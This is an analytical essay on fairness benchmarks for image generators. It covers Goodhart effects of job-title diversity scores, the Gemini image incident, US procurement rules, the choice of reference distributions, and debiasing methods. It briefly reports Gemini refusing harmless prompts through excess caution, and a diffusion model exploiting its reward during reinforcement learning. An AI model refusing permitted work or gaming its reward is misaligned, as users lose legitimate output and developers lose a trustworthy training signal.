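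Most audits set no limit on how far a developer should push the score. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), distinguishes "target fairness", which measures the distance to an ideal, from "threshold fairness", which also sets how close is close enough. It found that most of the literature uses only target fairness. A threshold would reduce the pressure to reach extreme scores, but it wouldn't distinguish A from B, since both would pass any threshold on open prompts.

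In causal Goodhart, the relationship between a measure and its goal breaks because of what someone does to raise the measure. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by changing them, without teaching anybody anything. Adding a random gender to every prompt similarly acts directly on what the benchmark counts. Smith and colleagues call appending demographic words to prompts "a superficial patch rather than a cure", because the model's own associations stay the same. Unlike changing grades, though, it achieves part of the goal, since a user who asks for a doctor gets a wider range of doctors. The damage is to fixed prompts, which the score leaves out.

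Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story, which they describe as only supposedly historical, in which British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding them. The equivalent here would be a company that wants good publicity and tunes its model for a score that outside researchers publish. The company needn't intend harm, and the image generator needn't be capable of strategy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applied the same four kinds of Goodhart to models that learn from an automatic estimate of quality. The possible adversary there was the model, and the paper set adversarial Goodhart aside because its models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the measure.

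The job-title case probably best fits a more specific category that Manheim and Garrabrant call an "ignored additional cause", in which the goal depends on several things and the measure is related to only some of them. Fair depiction depends on how the model handles both open and fixed prompts, but the score covers only the open ones. This did little harm while models mostly got fixed prompts right, because models then differed mainly on open prompts. It becomes a problem when a developer starts to override the demographics in prompts. If developers do this to meet a target they set for themselves, the failure is causal. If they do it because outsiders reward the score, it is also adversarial, as in the cobra story. The remedy in both cases is to add fixed prompts so that the measure includes the missing cause.

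El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. In the three-model example, going from C to A is harmful overall only if users send enough fixed prompts or care enough about errors on them. Nobody has published the figures needed to settle this for a real product.

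### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known case of over-diversification is Google's Gemini. In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to the Gemini chatbot. Gizmodo reported that, within weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that it seemed to refuse to draw white people. Friedrich and colleagues also mention female popes. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and apologised the next day.

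In the apology, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had wanted the feature to work for users all over the world. He wrote that someone who asks for football players, or a person walking a dog, may want to see a range of people, but someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for. Google wanted the behaviour of Model B in the worked example.

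Raghavan said that Google had tuned Gemini to vary the people it drew, but that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He said the model had also become much more cautious over time than Google intended, and had refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. A job-title score would miss this second fault as well, because a refusal to draw "a white veterinarian" doesn't affect the result for "a veterinarian".

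Raghavan's explanation closely matches the failure that the indifference argument predicts, but it doesn't establish that Google had optimised Gemini for a job-title benchmark. Google named no benchmark, and it didn't describe how it had done the tuning or which prompts it had used to check the results. Raghavan's statement is compatible with several explanations. Google may have tested only open prompts. It may also have tested prompts that state a race or gender, but too few that imply one through history, or it may have widened the range of people without using any score. Although the incident doesn't show what caused the failure, it does show that a large company can release a product that diversifies in the wrong places, even when it has strong reasons to avoid the embarrassment.

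We also can't tell from the pictures how often Gemini made these mistakes, because people share the most striking results. Researchers couldn't measure the rate afterwards because Google had turned the feature off. For that reason, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) left Gemini out of their test of historical accuracy in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They found that adding a diversity instruction to the prompt made DALL-E 3 less accurate about historical groups, which makes a similar cause in Gemini plausible but doesn't establish it.

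### The US procurement rule

The US government later used pictures like these to justify a rule on which AI systems it buys. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he writes that "one major AI model" depicted historical figures, including Vikings, the Pope and the Founding Fathers, as the wrong race or sex. He doesn't name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* identifies the 2024 cases behind the order as Google's Gemini and Meta's Imagine.

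Trump also gives a cause, writing that the model was "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy" (DEI is diversity, equity and inclusion). If he means Gemini, this goes further than Google's account. Raghavan confirmed that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people, but he described the historical errors as an oversight, not a deliberate trade-off.

The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" includes historical accuracy, and "ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Contracts must require compliance, and a vendor that fails to fix a violation in reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system. But the order defines a language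 model as one that generates "natural-language responses", so its main requirements don't cover image generators, even though its first example is about images.

The order's treatment of diversity has a gap similar to that in job-title scores. Its definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". Read literally, that covers Model B as well as Model A, because B also deliberately changes the mix of people, though only on open prompts. Model C, which nobody has adjusted, would probably be acceptable even though it draws nine in ten doctors as men. However, vendors can meet the order's neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as system prompts and evaluations.

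On 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026 (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). For image tools, he asks only that agencies use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding what documentation to request. The memorandum expires after two years unless the director decides otherwise.

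Agencies that want more than the basic documents can ask a vendor for the results and methods of its own bias evaluations. Vought doesn't prescribe a benchmark, so a vendor of something like Model A could submit a perfect job-title score. An agency that looked only at that score would learn nothing about the kind of error Trump cites in the order. The methods would help if someone at the agency noticed that all the prompts were open. Hickok (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, criticised the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

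The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, has proposed a stricter contract clause for language models. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, a law firm's summary of the June 2026 version, the government could run unannounced tests with its own benchmarks and keep those benchmarks secret unless it took action against a contractor for biased AI. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August 2026, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an industry association, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Secret tests are harder for a vendor to tune for, but secrecy doesn't help if the prompts are all of one kind. If agencies applied the same approach to image generators and tested only historical figures, Model A would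 fail, and Models B and C would get the same perfect score.

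## The case against any fixed target share

Adding fixed prompts to a job-title benchmark would expose Model A, the hypothetical generator that picks a gender at random even for "an actress", but it wouldn't settle how to score the open prompts. To decide whether a hundred pictures of "a nurse" are biased, a benchmark designer needs a reference distribution, and a third position in this dispute is that nobody can justify choosing any particular one. Even OpenAI, which publishes demographic shares for its own pictures, says there is no single correct balance.

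The main candidates for a target are equal shares, national labour statistics, the world's population, the population where the user lives, the model's training data and users' preferences. A model that matches one of them will usually not match the others.

Equal shares are the usual choice. They need no data, work for every job, and don't carry past discrimination into new pictures. But people's estimates of who does a job move towards the mix they see, so regularly seeing pictures in which half the nurses are men would probably lead some viewers to greatly overestimate the share of nurses who are men.

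Labour statistics avoid that problem, because a model that matches them gives viewers an accurate impression of the workforce. The main objection, which Naik and Nushi raised when they used such figures, is that the workforce is itself partly a product of bias. A model that copies it will draw few female engineers for as long as there are few. The figures also have gaps. USAFacts' *How many nurses are there in the US?* leaves out occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers because no demographic data are available for them. Puppeteers and lexicographers, two of the occupations in DALL-Eval, probably fall below that threshold.

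### One set of nurses, two verdicts

About 87% of registered nurses in the United States were women in 2025, according to USAFacts. The figure comes from the Current Population Survey, the household survey used to produce official US employment statistics. Data USA's *Registered nurses* gives 87.8% for 2024, so it hardly matters which source is used.

Suppose a generator makes 100 pictures of "a nurse" and 90 of them show women. The developer then adjusts the model until the share of women falls to 70% and then to 50%.

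| Women among the pictures | L2 distance from equal shares | L2 distance from the US labour figure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.52 |

The original pictures are badly skewed when measured against equal shares, and balancing them removes that bias completely. But they are nearly unbiased when measured against the labour figure, since chance could easily produce a gap of three percentage points in 100 pictures, and balancing them creates a large bias. Model B from the earlier example randomises gender only where the prompt leaves it open. It would show the correct gender whenever the prompt specifies one and still be 0.52 away from the labour figure here.

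A compromise target between 50% and 87% women doesn't reduce the combined gap from the two references, which is 37 points anywhere in that range. Outside the range, the share of women is either too high by both references or too low by both. In Naik and Nushi's audit, Stable Diffusion drew almost no men as nurses, which is too few by either reference. The choice of reference therefore matters much less for extreme skews than for moderate ones.

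Even the labour figure varies by type of nurse. USAFacts also reports that women make up about 90% of licensed practical and vocational nurses and 90.5% of nurse practitioners, so the designer has to decide which jobs the word "nurse" covers, as well as which country's figures to use.

Users rarely see a distribution. If a generator returns four pictures of nurses at a time and matches the labour figure exactly, 57% of the sets will contain only women. Someone who asks once will more often than not get a set that could have come from a model that never draws male nurses. With equal shares, only about 6% of the sets would be all women.

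The choice of reference affects real results too. Klassert and colleagues sorted their 151 occupations into six categories. For technical and engineering jobs, 74% of the faces their five models generated from English prompts were male, as were 66% of those from German prompts. That is a clear male skew compared with equal shares. But compared with German employment statistics for 2024, every model except Playground v2.5 drew too few men in these jobs. This comparison is rough because the official sectors don't fully match the 151 occupations.

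### The world, or the user's country

A company with users everywhere, such as Google, has a reason to use the world's population as its reference. Doing so also keeps one rich country's workforce from becoming the standard for everyone else. But more than a third of the world's people live in China or India, and five nurses drawn at random from the world's population would look like the staff of very few real hospitals. Population shares also don't measure who does a particular job.

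Matching the population where the user lives would produce more familiar pictures. A teacher in Lagos who wants a classroom poster of a doctor probably has a Nigerian doctor in mind. But the developer would have to guess the user's location, perhaps from the language of the prompt, and many languages are spoken on several continents. The pictures would also exclude women from any profession that the user's country keeps them out of.

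It is hard to tell local fit from bias. When Klassert and colleagues switched from English to German prompts, the share of White faces from SD 3 Medium rose from 68% to 97%. They treat this as stronger bias, which it is if the target is equal shares. Someone who favours a local reference might reply that people who write in German mostly live in countries where most people are White. But Germany's official statistics don't classify people by race, so there is no official share to compare with the 97%. Nothing suggests that the model's developer intended the shift. With Playground v2.5, the White share fell slightly, from 91% in English to 88% in German.

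### Training data and the Bias Amplification Paradox

Few people would argue that pictures scraped from the web show the right mix of engineers, but they are still a useful reference for checking whether a model amplifies the imbalance in its training data or only reproduces it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) tested this in two early versions of Stable Diffusion in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* and found that the result depends heavily on which training pictures they counted.

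They wrote four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of" an engineer, for each of 62 occupations, and generated 500 images per occupation and prompt, or 124,000 for each version of the model. They then sampled 500 training images per occupation from LAION, the web collection that Stable Diffusion learned from, choosing images whose captions mentioned the job. CLIP labelled the gender of the faces in both sets. If $G$ is the percentage of women among the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage among the training pictures, the amplification for a job is

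$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

In the paper's example, women make up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those in the generated ones. The gap from an even split grows from 25 points to 40, an amplification of 15 points. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, amplification averaged 12.57 points across all jobs and prompts.

Much of that amplification came from a mismatch between captions and prompts. About 60% of the captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts never did. People also mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. The captions stated it for 68% of female mechanics but 30% of male ones. Among engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, 10% were women, the same share as in the model's images, so that comparison shows no amplification.

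Seshadri and colleagues repeated the measurement with captions that increasingly resembled the prompts, and finally used the captions themselves as prompts.

| Comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the job | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts that also don't state gender | 4.35 |
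| The captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure makes the model look better than it should, because many of those captions specified a gender, which the model drew 98% of the time. For captions that didn't specify gender, the figure was 2.05. Both figures are small but statistically different from zero.

This doesn't mean the model is unbiased. It has learned that an engineer whose gender isn't mentioned is usually a man, so a user who types "an engineer" tends to get images of men. But the study does undermine the idea that the training data supply one reference share for each job. The share of women among engineers is 25% in one set of captions and 10% in another, and both figures are correct. The same problem weakens AlDahoul and colleagues' evidence that SDXL does more than reflect its training data, because their sample included captions with words such as "woman", which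 specify the gender that their prompt left open.

The formula also reintroduces equal shares as a reference point, because it measures the skew in both the training data and the output from 50%. A job that went from 70% women in the training data to 70% men in the output would have an amplification of zero. Seshadri and colleagues therefore excluded jobs whose skew changed direction. They also point out that a comparison with real-world statistics instead measures how well the data and the model together reflect reality.

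### What users prefer

The pictures are for the people who ask for them, so there is good reason to consult those people, but their preferences may be stereotyped. Participants in Kay and colleagues' experiment tended to choose pictures that matched the majority gender in a job. A majority vote could also override the people whom the pictures misrepresent.

In a project called BAFIS (Battle-Arena for Fair Image Synthesis), Klassert and colleagues tested how well bias scores agree with users' judgements. They generated 21,140 images from 1,057 prompts and built a website where visitors compared two unnamed models. Visitors saw up to four pictures from each model for the same prompt, then voted separately on bias, image quality and how well the pictures matched the prompt. They could also declare a tie or call both models bad. A month of voting produced 459 comparisons and 1,377 votes, a third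 of them on bias. The researchers turned the votes into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to estimate players' strength from wins and losses.

The ratings agreed only partly with the measured shares. DALL-E 3 came closest to equal shares for both gender and race and had the best overall rating for bias, but voters rated Midjourney v6.1 highest in English. FLUX.1-dev came fourth of the five models in English, although its overall gender split on prompts such as "the face of an accountant" was almost even.

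Midjourney's lead is too small to mean much. It was 11 Elo points in the more stable of the two calculations, which corresponds to winning about 52% of comparisons, and only 251 English comparisons were spread over ten pairs of models. The low rating for FLUX is more informative. Its faces were 87% White in English, and the two lowest-rated models were also the two with the highest share of White faces. Voters may have cared more about race than gender, or noticed skews in particular jobs that cancelled out in the overall split, but five models are too few to tell.

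The votes also can't show which reference users prefer. Klassert and colleagues defined the bias vote as a judgement of how the pictured people compared with "existing societal expectations". Under that definition, a voter who expects nurses to be women could rate four female nurses as unbiased, while one who expects equal treatment could rate them as biased. To protect voters' privacy, the researchers collected no personal details, so nobody knows whose expectations the ratings represent.

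### Difference awareness

The nurse example depends on an ambiguity, because someone who types "a nurse" hasn't said whether the pictures should show the profession as it is or as it ought to be. *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, a study of language models by Angelina Wang and colleagues, classifies fairness tests by how they handle this ambiguity. A descriptive test covers facts about the world, such as which racial group was over-represented among US social and human service assistants in 2020. A normative test covers what ought to happen, and its answers depend on values that the designer should state. A correlation test leaves it unclear which of the two it covers, for example by comparing how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as".

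A job-title score is a correlation test in this sense until the designer chooses a reference. Comparing it with labour statistics makes it a descriptive test, and comparing it with equal shares makes it a normative one, so the two tests can give different results for nurses without either being wrong. Wang and colleagues accept correlation tests as a way to find places that need a closer look.

Their larger complaint is that most tests reward a model for ignoring group differences. Of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models, they found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. Only three both had fully specified questions and required the model to recognise a difference. For example, the US military draft applies to men but not women, and a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Jews.

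To test this ability, which they call difference awareness, they wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four sets are descriptive and cover religion, occupations, law and asylum. The other four are normative and cover harmful assumptions, harmful statements, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. In each set, 1,000 questions call for a distinction between two groups and 1,000 call for treating them the same. If $A$ is the number of correct answers in the first half, and $W$ is the number of times the model wrongly singles out a group in the second half, then

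$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{1000} \qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A + W}$$

A model that treats all groups alike scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that always singles out a group, and picks the right one whenever there is a real difference, scores 1 on difference awareness but 0.5 on contextual awareness. Random guessing scores about a third on both.

Wang and colleagues tested ten language models in late 2024. The two that did best on older bias tests, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on those tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias lowered their difference awareness in nearly every case, even on factual questions. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would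 answer that neither gender was. Telling models to pay more attention to group differences raised their difference awareness but lowered their contextual awareness.

The low scores on the normative sets are harder to interpret, because they count as errors only if one accepts the answer key. The questions in the affirmative action set are about whether there should be more effort to raise a group's representation in an occupation, and someone who opposes affirmative action would choose different answers to many of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these values are contestable, and they advise against averaging the eight sets into one score.

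### Inability or shortcut

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the failures. It proposes that language models do something like "heuristic substitution", the psychologists' term for answering an easy question in place of a hard one. On this account, working out whether a group difference matters and what follows from it is hard, so the models default to treating everyone the same, even if they could recognise the difference.

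They tested this by splitting the task into two steps. The model first decides whether a question calls for equal or different treatment, then answers it with that decision in view. They used only the four normative sets, since failures on the descriptive ones might come from missing facts. Across ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, the two-step method had the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. One of the competing methods gave the model a worked pair of examples from the same set. In seven models, they also identified neurons (small units inside the network) linked to equal or different treatment. When six of those models answered normally, the activity of these neurons leaned towards equal treatment on more than 70% of the questions.

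The result is weaker than 28 out of 40 suggests. Half the questions call for different treatment, but Llama 3 8B chose it in the first step for at least 98.9% of the questions in every set. GPT-5.6 Luna chose it for 97% of the affirmative action questions and 11% of those on cultural appropriation. A model that almost always chooses different treatment can raise its difference awareness score without getting better at telling the cases apart, because the score counts only the questions where a difference matters. Zhang and colleagues recognise this, concluding that the shortcut has partly moved into the first step. They also found that supplying the correct first-step decision barely changed the final answers on two of the four sets. Their evidence supports the view that equal treatment is partly a default that prompting can shift, but it doesn't establish that the models depart from it in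 the right cases.

Neither study tested image generators, so their numbers don't apply here. No single picture of "a nurse" is right or wrong in the way that an answer to a multiple-choice question is. The method suits fixed prompts better, where a picture can clearly show the wrong people.

The failures may still affect the images, because a language model often processes the user's prompt before the image generator does. DALL-E 3 automatically rewrites prompts before drawing, and the context-aware method from Friedrich and colleagues uses Llama 3 to identify which attributes a prompt leaves open. If the language model applies one rule to every prompt, the generator will follow it.

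Wang and colleagues also describe a way to avoid choosing for the user. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't specify gender, and Google Translate has offered both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" in English. An image generator could similarly ask what the user wants, or show varied images and let the user narrow them down. Many people won't answer the question, so the developer still needs a default mix, but its exact shares would matter less.

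### Who draws the categories

All the references that rely on counting people by race assume that the racial categories are settled. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness research wrongly treats race as a fixed attribute of a person, when history, institutions and relations between groups have shaped what the categories mean. One of their examples is COMPAS, software that estimated whether US defendants would reoffend. The best-known analysis of it relied on data from a county sheriff's office. The racial categories in those data nearly matched the US census, except that "Hispanic" was a race and Pacific Islanders had no category. Jeff Larson, one of the journalists who published the analysis, told Hanna and colleagues he didn't know how the county had decided each defendant's race.

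The same problem is worse for generated faces, since there is nobody to ask. The choice of categories can also change which groups seem under-represented. With English prompts, DALL-E 3's faces in the BAFIS data were 43% White, 16% Black, 17% Asian and 23% Indian. Equal shares of four groups would be 25% each, so Asian and Indian people are both under-represented. If we count them as one group, as the US census does, they make up 41% of the same faces against a target of 33%, so they are over-represented.

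Equal-share formulas also treat the groups as interchangeable, so swapping the labels "White" and "Black" changes neither the entropy nor the distance from equal shares. A model that draws only White people for "a judge" and only Black people for "a prisoner" gets the same score on both prompts, and so does a model that does the reverse, even though the two would not reinforce the same stereotypes. Wang and colleagues account for this difference in their questions about harm by counting an assumption that matches a stereotype as worse than one that doesn't.

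Defenders of measurement can reply that some summary number is still needed. Without counts, nobody would know that 91% of the faces Playground v2.5 generated from English prompts were White, or whether the next version was better. Hanna and colleagues themselves accept that measuring race is important for finding out whether a system affects groups differently. They also reject a proposal to replace racial categories with groupings that an algorithm finds in data, because race, though socially constructed, still shapes people's lives.

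This is a good argument for counting, but it doesn't justify a single target. A benchmark can publish the shares themselves, explain who or what assigned the categories, and show how far the shares are from several references. Readers who prefer another reference can then work out their own score. However, a company could quote whichever result makes its model look best, citing the labour figure if 90% of the nurses in its images are women and equal shares if half of them are. Benchmark designers can limit this by choosing the references and explaining their choice before they see any results.

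## What optimising for spread does to prompts that fix who is shown

To make a model's pictures match a chosen reference distribution, developers can reward spread during training, fine-tune towards target shares, steer each picture while the model generates it, or add a request for diversity to the prompt. Papers that propose such methods usually test them on job titles, so there is plenty of evidence about open prompts but much less about prompts that fix who is shown.

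### A reward for diverse skin tones

The most direct case is *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024), in which a team at Pinterest and MIT trained Stable Diffusion 2 on a demographic score. In reinforcement learning, a formula gives each result a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward results more likely.

They collected 240 million Pinterest images of people, had a captioning model describe each one, and kept only the captions. In each training step, Stable Diffusion drew 16 pictures for each of 128 captions. A classifier sorted the people into four skin tones, from dark to light. If $p_i$ is the share of a caption's 16 pictures in tone $i$, the reward is

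$$R = -\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4} \left(p_i - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2}$$

This is the negative L2 distance from equal shares. Sixteen pictures score 0, the maximum, if there are four in each tone, and −0.87 if all are in one tone.

The formula doesn't include the caption, so for "a Viking chieftain", 16 light-skinned men would score −0.87 and an even spread would score 0, exactly as for "a dentist". Reinforcement learning can also use rewards that depend on the caption, and the same paper uses two of them. One is ImageReward, a model that predicts how much people will like a picture, given its caption. The other checks whether the picture contains the objects that the caption names.

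Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and removed captions with terms for race or ethnicity, such as "African" or "Asian", so the reward never penalised the model for following an explicit request for either. But a caption that fixes skin tone through a historical setting, or by naming a real person, could pass the filter. Such captions are probably rare, because captioning models mostly write generic descriptions. The filter also removes the most obvious examples of captions for which the model should keep skin tone constant, so the model can't learn from the reward to tell them from captions that leave skin tone open.

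They tested the trained model on 100 jobs, with prompts such as "a portrait of a police officer", and on 200 descriptions of people with random objects. The distance from equal shares of the four skin tones fell from 0.556 to 0.453 on the jobs and from 0.576 to 0.498 on the descriptions. These improvements are modest, since a model that splits its pictures evenly between two of the four tones scores 0.5. Neither set was designed to check whether the model still follows prompts that determine skin tone.

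The human evaluation has the same gap. For skin tone, raters saw two sets of six pictures and chose the more diverse one. In a separate evaluation of the model trained on human preference, the researchers told raters that a picture of a boy is wrong if the prompt asks for a little girl at a sewing machine. They didn't ask raters to look for such demographic errors when judging the model trained for diversity.

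They did measure what each reward did to the qualities that the other two rewards target.

| Reward used in training | Predicted human preference (higher is better) | Named objects detected (higher is better) | L2 distance from equal skin-tone shares (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| Human preference | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Named objects | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
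| Skin-tone diversity | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
| All three | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

Training for diversity alone made the pictures less appealing and less likely to contain the right objects, while training for human preference alone made skin tones less diverse. When Zhang and colleagues used all three rewards, the model improved on all three measures and kept most of the gain in diversity. This supports the remedy of adding the missing part of the goal to the measure. But none of the three measures counts wrong skin tones on prompts that specify who is shown. ImageReward may penalise some of these errors because it compares the picture with the caption, so the model trained on all three rewards could make fewer of them than the one trained for diversity alone.

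Alongside the reward training, Zhang and colleagues kept training the model on its original task of removing noise from real captioned images, using 12 million from LAION. They added this step to stop the model from exploiting the reward. Without it, the pictures became grainy and less realistic, so the step does protect image quality. It may also protect prompts that fix who is shown, because some of the captions probably name a race or a historical figure, which would help the model retain its ability to draw them. Nobody has measured this.

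### Fine-tuning towards target shares

*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for training an image generator towards a target distribution. Suppose the target is equal shares of men and women, and a batch of 24 pictures of "an electrician" shows 20 men and four women. The method repeatedly draws 24 random gender labels from the target distribution and assigns them to the pictures to match a classifier's gender predictions as closely as possible. On average, about eight of the men receive the label "female", usually those with the lowest classifier scores for "male". The loss, a number that training tries to reduce, then pushes each picture towards its most frequent label, but skips pictures whose labels vary too much between draws.

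A second loss keeps each picture similar to the one the original model would have generated from the same starting noise. It is weaker for pictures whose gender or race has to change, and weakest on the face. A third loss keeps faces realistic.

None of these losses includes a check for whether the prompt already specifies an attribute. The method could still handle such prompts, because the developer chooses the target distribution and could, for example, include "an actress" in the training prompts with a target of 100% women. But in their main experiments, Shen and colleagues set equal shares for every prompt. They trained on 1,000 jobs and tested on 50 others, and every training prompt had the form "a photo of the face of a [job], a person".

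On the 50 new jobs, the average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 0.67 to 0.23, equivalent to a change from an 84:16 split to 62:38. Tuning for gender and race together reduced the gender gap to 0.16. The gap also narrowed on prompts very unlike the training template. It fell from 0.87 to 0.17 for "bartender at willard intercontinental makes mint julep" and from 0.80 to 0.23 for an oil painting of a philosopher.

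Shen and colleagues present this transfer as a strength, which it is for open prompts. But it also means that training on one narrow template changed how the model draws people in general. The training might therefore also affect images for "a pope", a prompt that differs from "a cardiologist" (one of the test jobs) mainly in a fact about the world that the training doesn't cover.

Tuning also changed attributes it didn't target. When Shen and colleagues tuned only for race, the gender gap rose from 0.67 to 0.74. When they tuned for gender and race, the share of people who looked about 40 or older fell from 20% to 15%. Both changes are small compared with the variation between jobs, so they may be partly chance. As with Zhang and colleagues' three rewards, the remedy was to measure the attribute that had drifted. Adding age as a third attribute, with a target of 25% older people, brought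 the share to 24.8% without making the results for gender or race worse.

Shen and colleagues later added prompts about sports, job prompts with artistic styles, and personal descriptions such as "hot personal trainer", and scored them all by how evenly the people are spread. They also used CLIP to measure how closely each picture matches its prompt, and the average for the template prompts stayed at 0.39 after tuning. That is weak evidence about prompts that specify who is shown, since a man and a woman match "a cardiologist" equally well.

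They also compared the original and tuned models on a random sample of 19 prompts written by real users, with six pictures per prompt from each model. Random sampling is a sensible way to look for unexpected damage, but a sample this small may include few or no prompts that specify a person's gender or race.

### Steering at the moment of drawing

Other methods intervene while the model turns noise into a picture, without changing its weights. *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) uses a lookup table of concepts known to produce skewed pictures. If the prompt contains one, such as "firefighter", the software pushes the picture towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse, with equal odds. The user can change the odds, for instance to match a country's labour statistics.

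Friedrich and colleagues tested the method on 150 jobs with the prompt "A photo of the face of a [job]". They counted a job as fair if women made up between 46% and 54% of the pictures. Stable Diffusion's medians for male-leaning and female-leaning jobs were both well outside that range, while Fair Diffusion's were both inside it. One job for which the method worked poorly was "dishwasher", probably because the model often interpreted the word as the machine.

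The direction of the push doesn't depend on what the model would have drawn without it. If the table is matched on job names alone, "a female firefighter" would also trigger it, and half the pictures would get a push towards "male person". The push might not change who is shown, because the prompt still contains the word "female". The main experiments don't include such a prompt, so they don't show whether it would.

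The table does limit the damage, however, because a prompt about the Founding Fathers triggers nothing unless somebody has listed them. Shen and colleagues criticise this design because it can't help with unlisted jobs, but it also protects unlisted fixed prompts. A method that generalises better to new open prompts may also affect more of the prompts that it should leave alone.

A more recent method, Entanglement-Free Attention, has no such table. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed it to solve a different kind of spillover. Their paper, *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, shows that when earlier methods varied the man's race in the prompt "face of successful man with his house", they also changed the house and gave some racial groups run-down homes. Those pictures would count as an improvement on a job-title score.

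To prevent this, Park and colleagues trained a small add-on network that controls where and how strongly an attribute is added to a picture. For each picture, the software picks a gender or race at random with equal odds, and the network applies it mainly to the person. Across 36 jobs with 160 pictures each, the gender gap fell from 0.71 to 0.06. Flipping a fair coin for each picture would also give a gap of about 0.06, so on open prompts the method does almost exactly what the hypothetical Model A does.

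Park and colleagues' training method gives a reason to worry about prompts that specify who is shown. To teach the network to add "female", they added noise to pictures of women and had the model reconstruct them with a prompt that described a male person. They did this to imitate prompts such as "a doctor", which state no gender but for which the model tends to produce men. If a user asks for "a male doctor" and the random draw comes out female, the network is in nearly the same situation as in training, where the prompt was explicitly male and the correct output was a woman.

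Park and colleagues tested carefully for other kinds of damage. They found that their method changed the original model's backgrounds much less than earlier methods did. They also tested it on 14,926 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, using only captions of scenes without people. Neither test can detect a wrong gender, because the first covers only backgrounds and the second only scenes without people.

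A third test used the full set of about 30,000 COCO captions, many of which specify "a man" or "a woman". Park and colleagues report only overall image quality and the average match between picture and caption, not the gender of the people shown. But they give averages both for all captions and for captions without people, so we can estimate the match for captions with people. It falls from about 26.4 to 26.3 in the version that randomises gender. The drop would probably be larger if the method often drew women for "a man". In the version that randomises gender and race together, the match falls to about 25.8, although it doesn't fall at all on captions without people. Wrong genders could explain this, but so could other changes in how people look. Running a gender classifier on the pictures would give a much clearer answer.

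The same paper includes an independent test of Shen and colleagues' tuned model. Tuning reduced the gender gap only from 0.71 to 0.48 on plain job prompts, and to 0.56 when the prompt included a background such as a workshop. The jobs and classifier differ from those in the original paper, so the results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that the tuning transfers less well to new wording than Shen and colleagues' own tests imply, which would limit both its benefit for open prompts and any harm to fixed ones.

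### Asking for diversity in the prompt

Adding words to the prompt is the easiest method, and anyone can use it. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, tried it on five models and five jobs. The plain prompts were like "A CEO in an office". The fairness prompts added an instruction to depict one person, avoid stereotypes and "Ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch". Each model generated ten pictures per job with each prompt, and human annotators labelled them. The table shows the percentage of women without and with the instruction.

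| Model | CEO | Software engineer | Athlete | Nurse | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70 → 100 | 60 → 100 | 90 → 71 | 30 → 29 | 70 → 60 |
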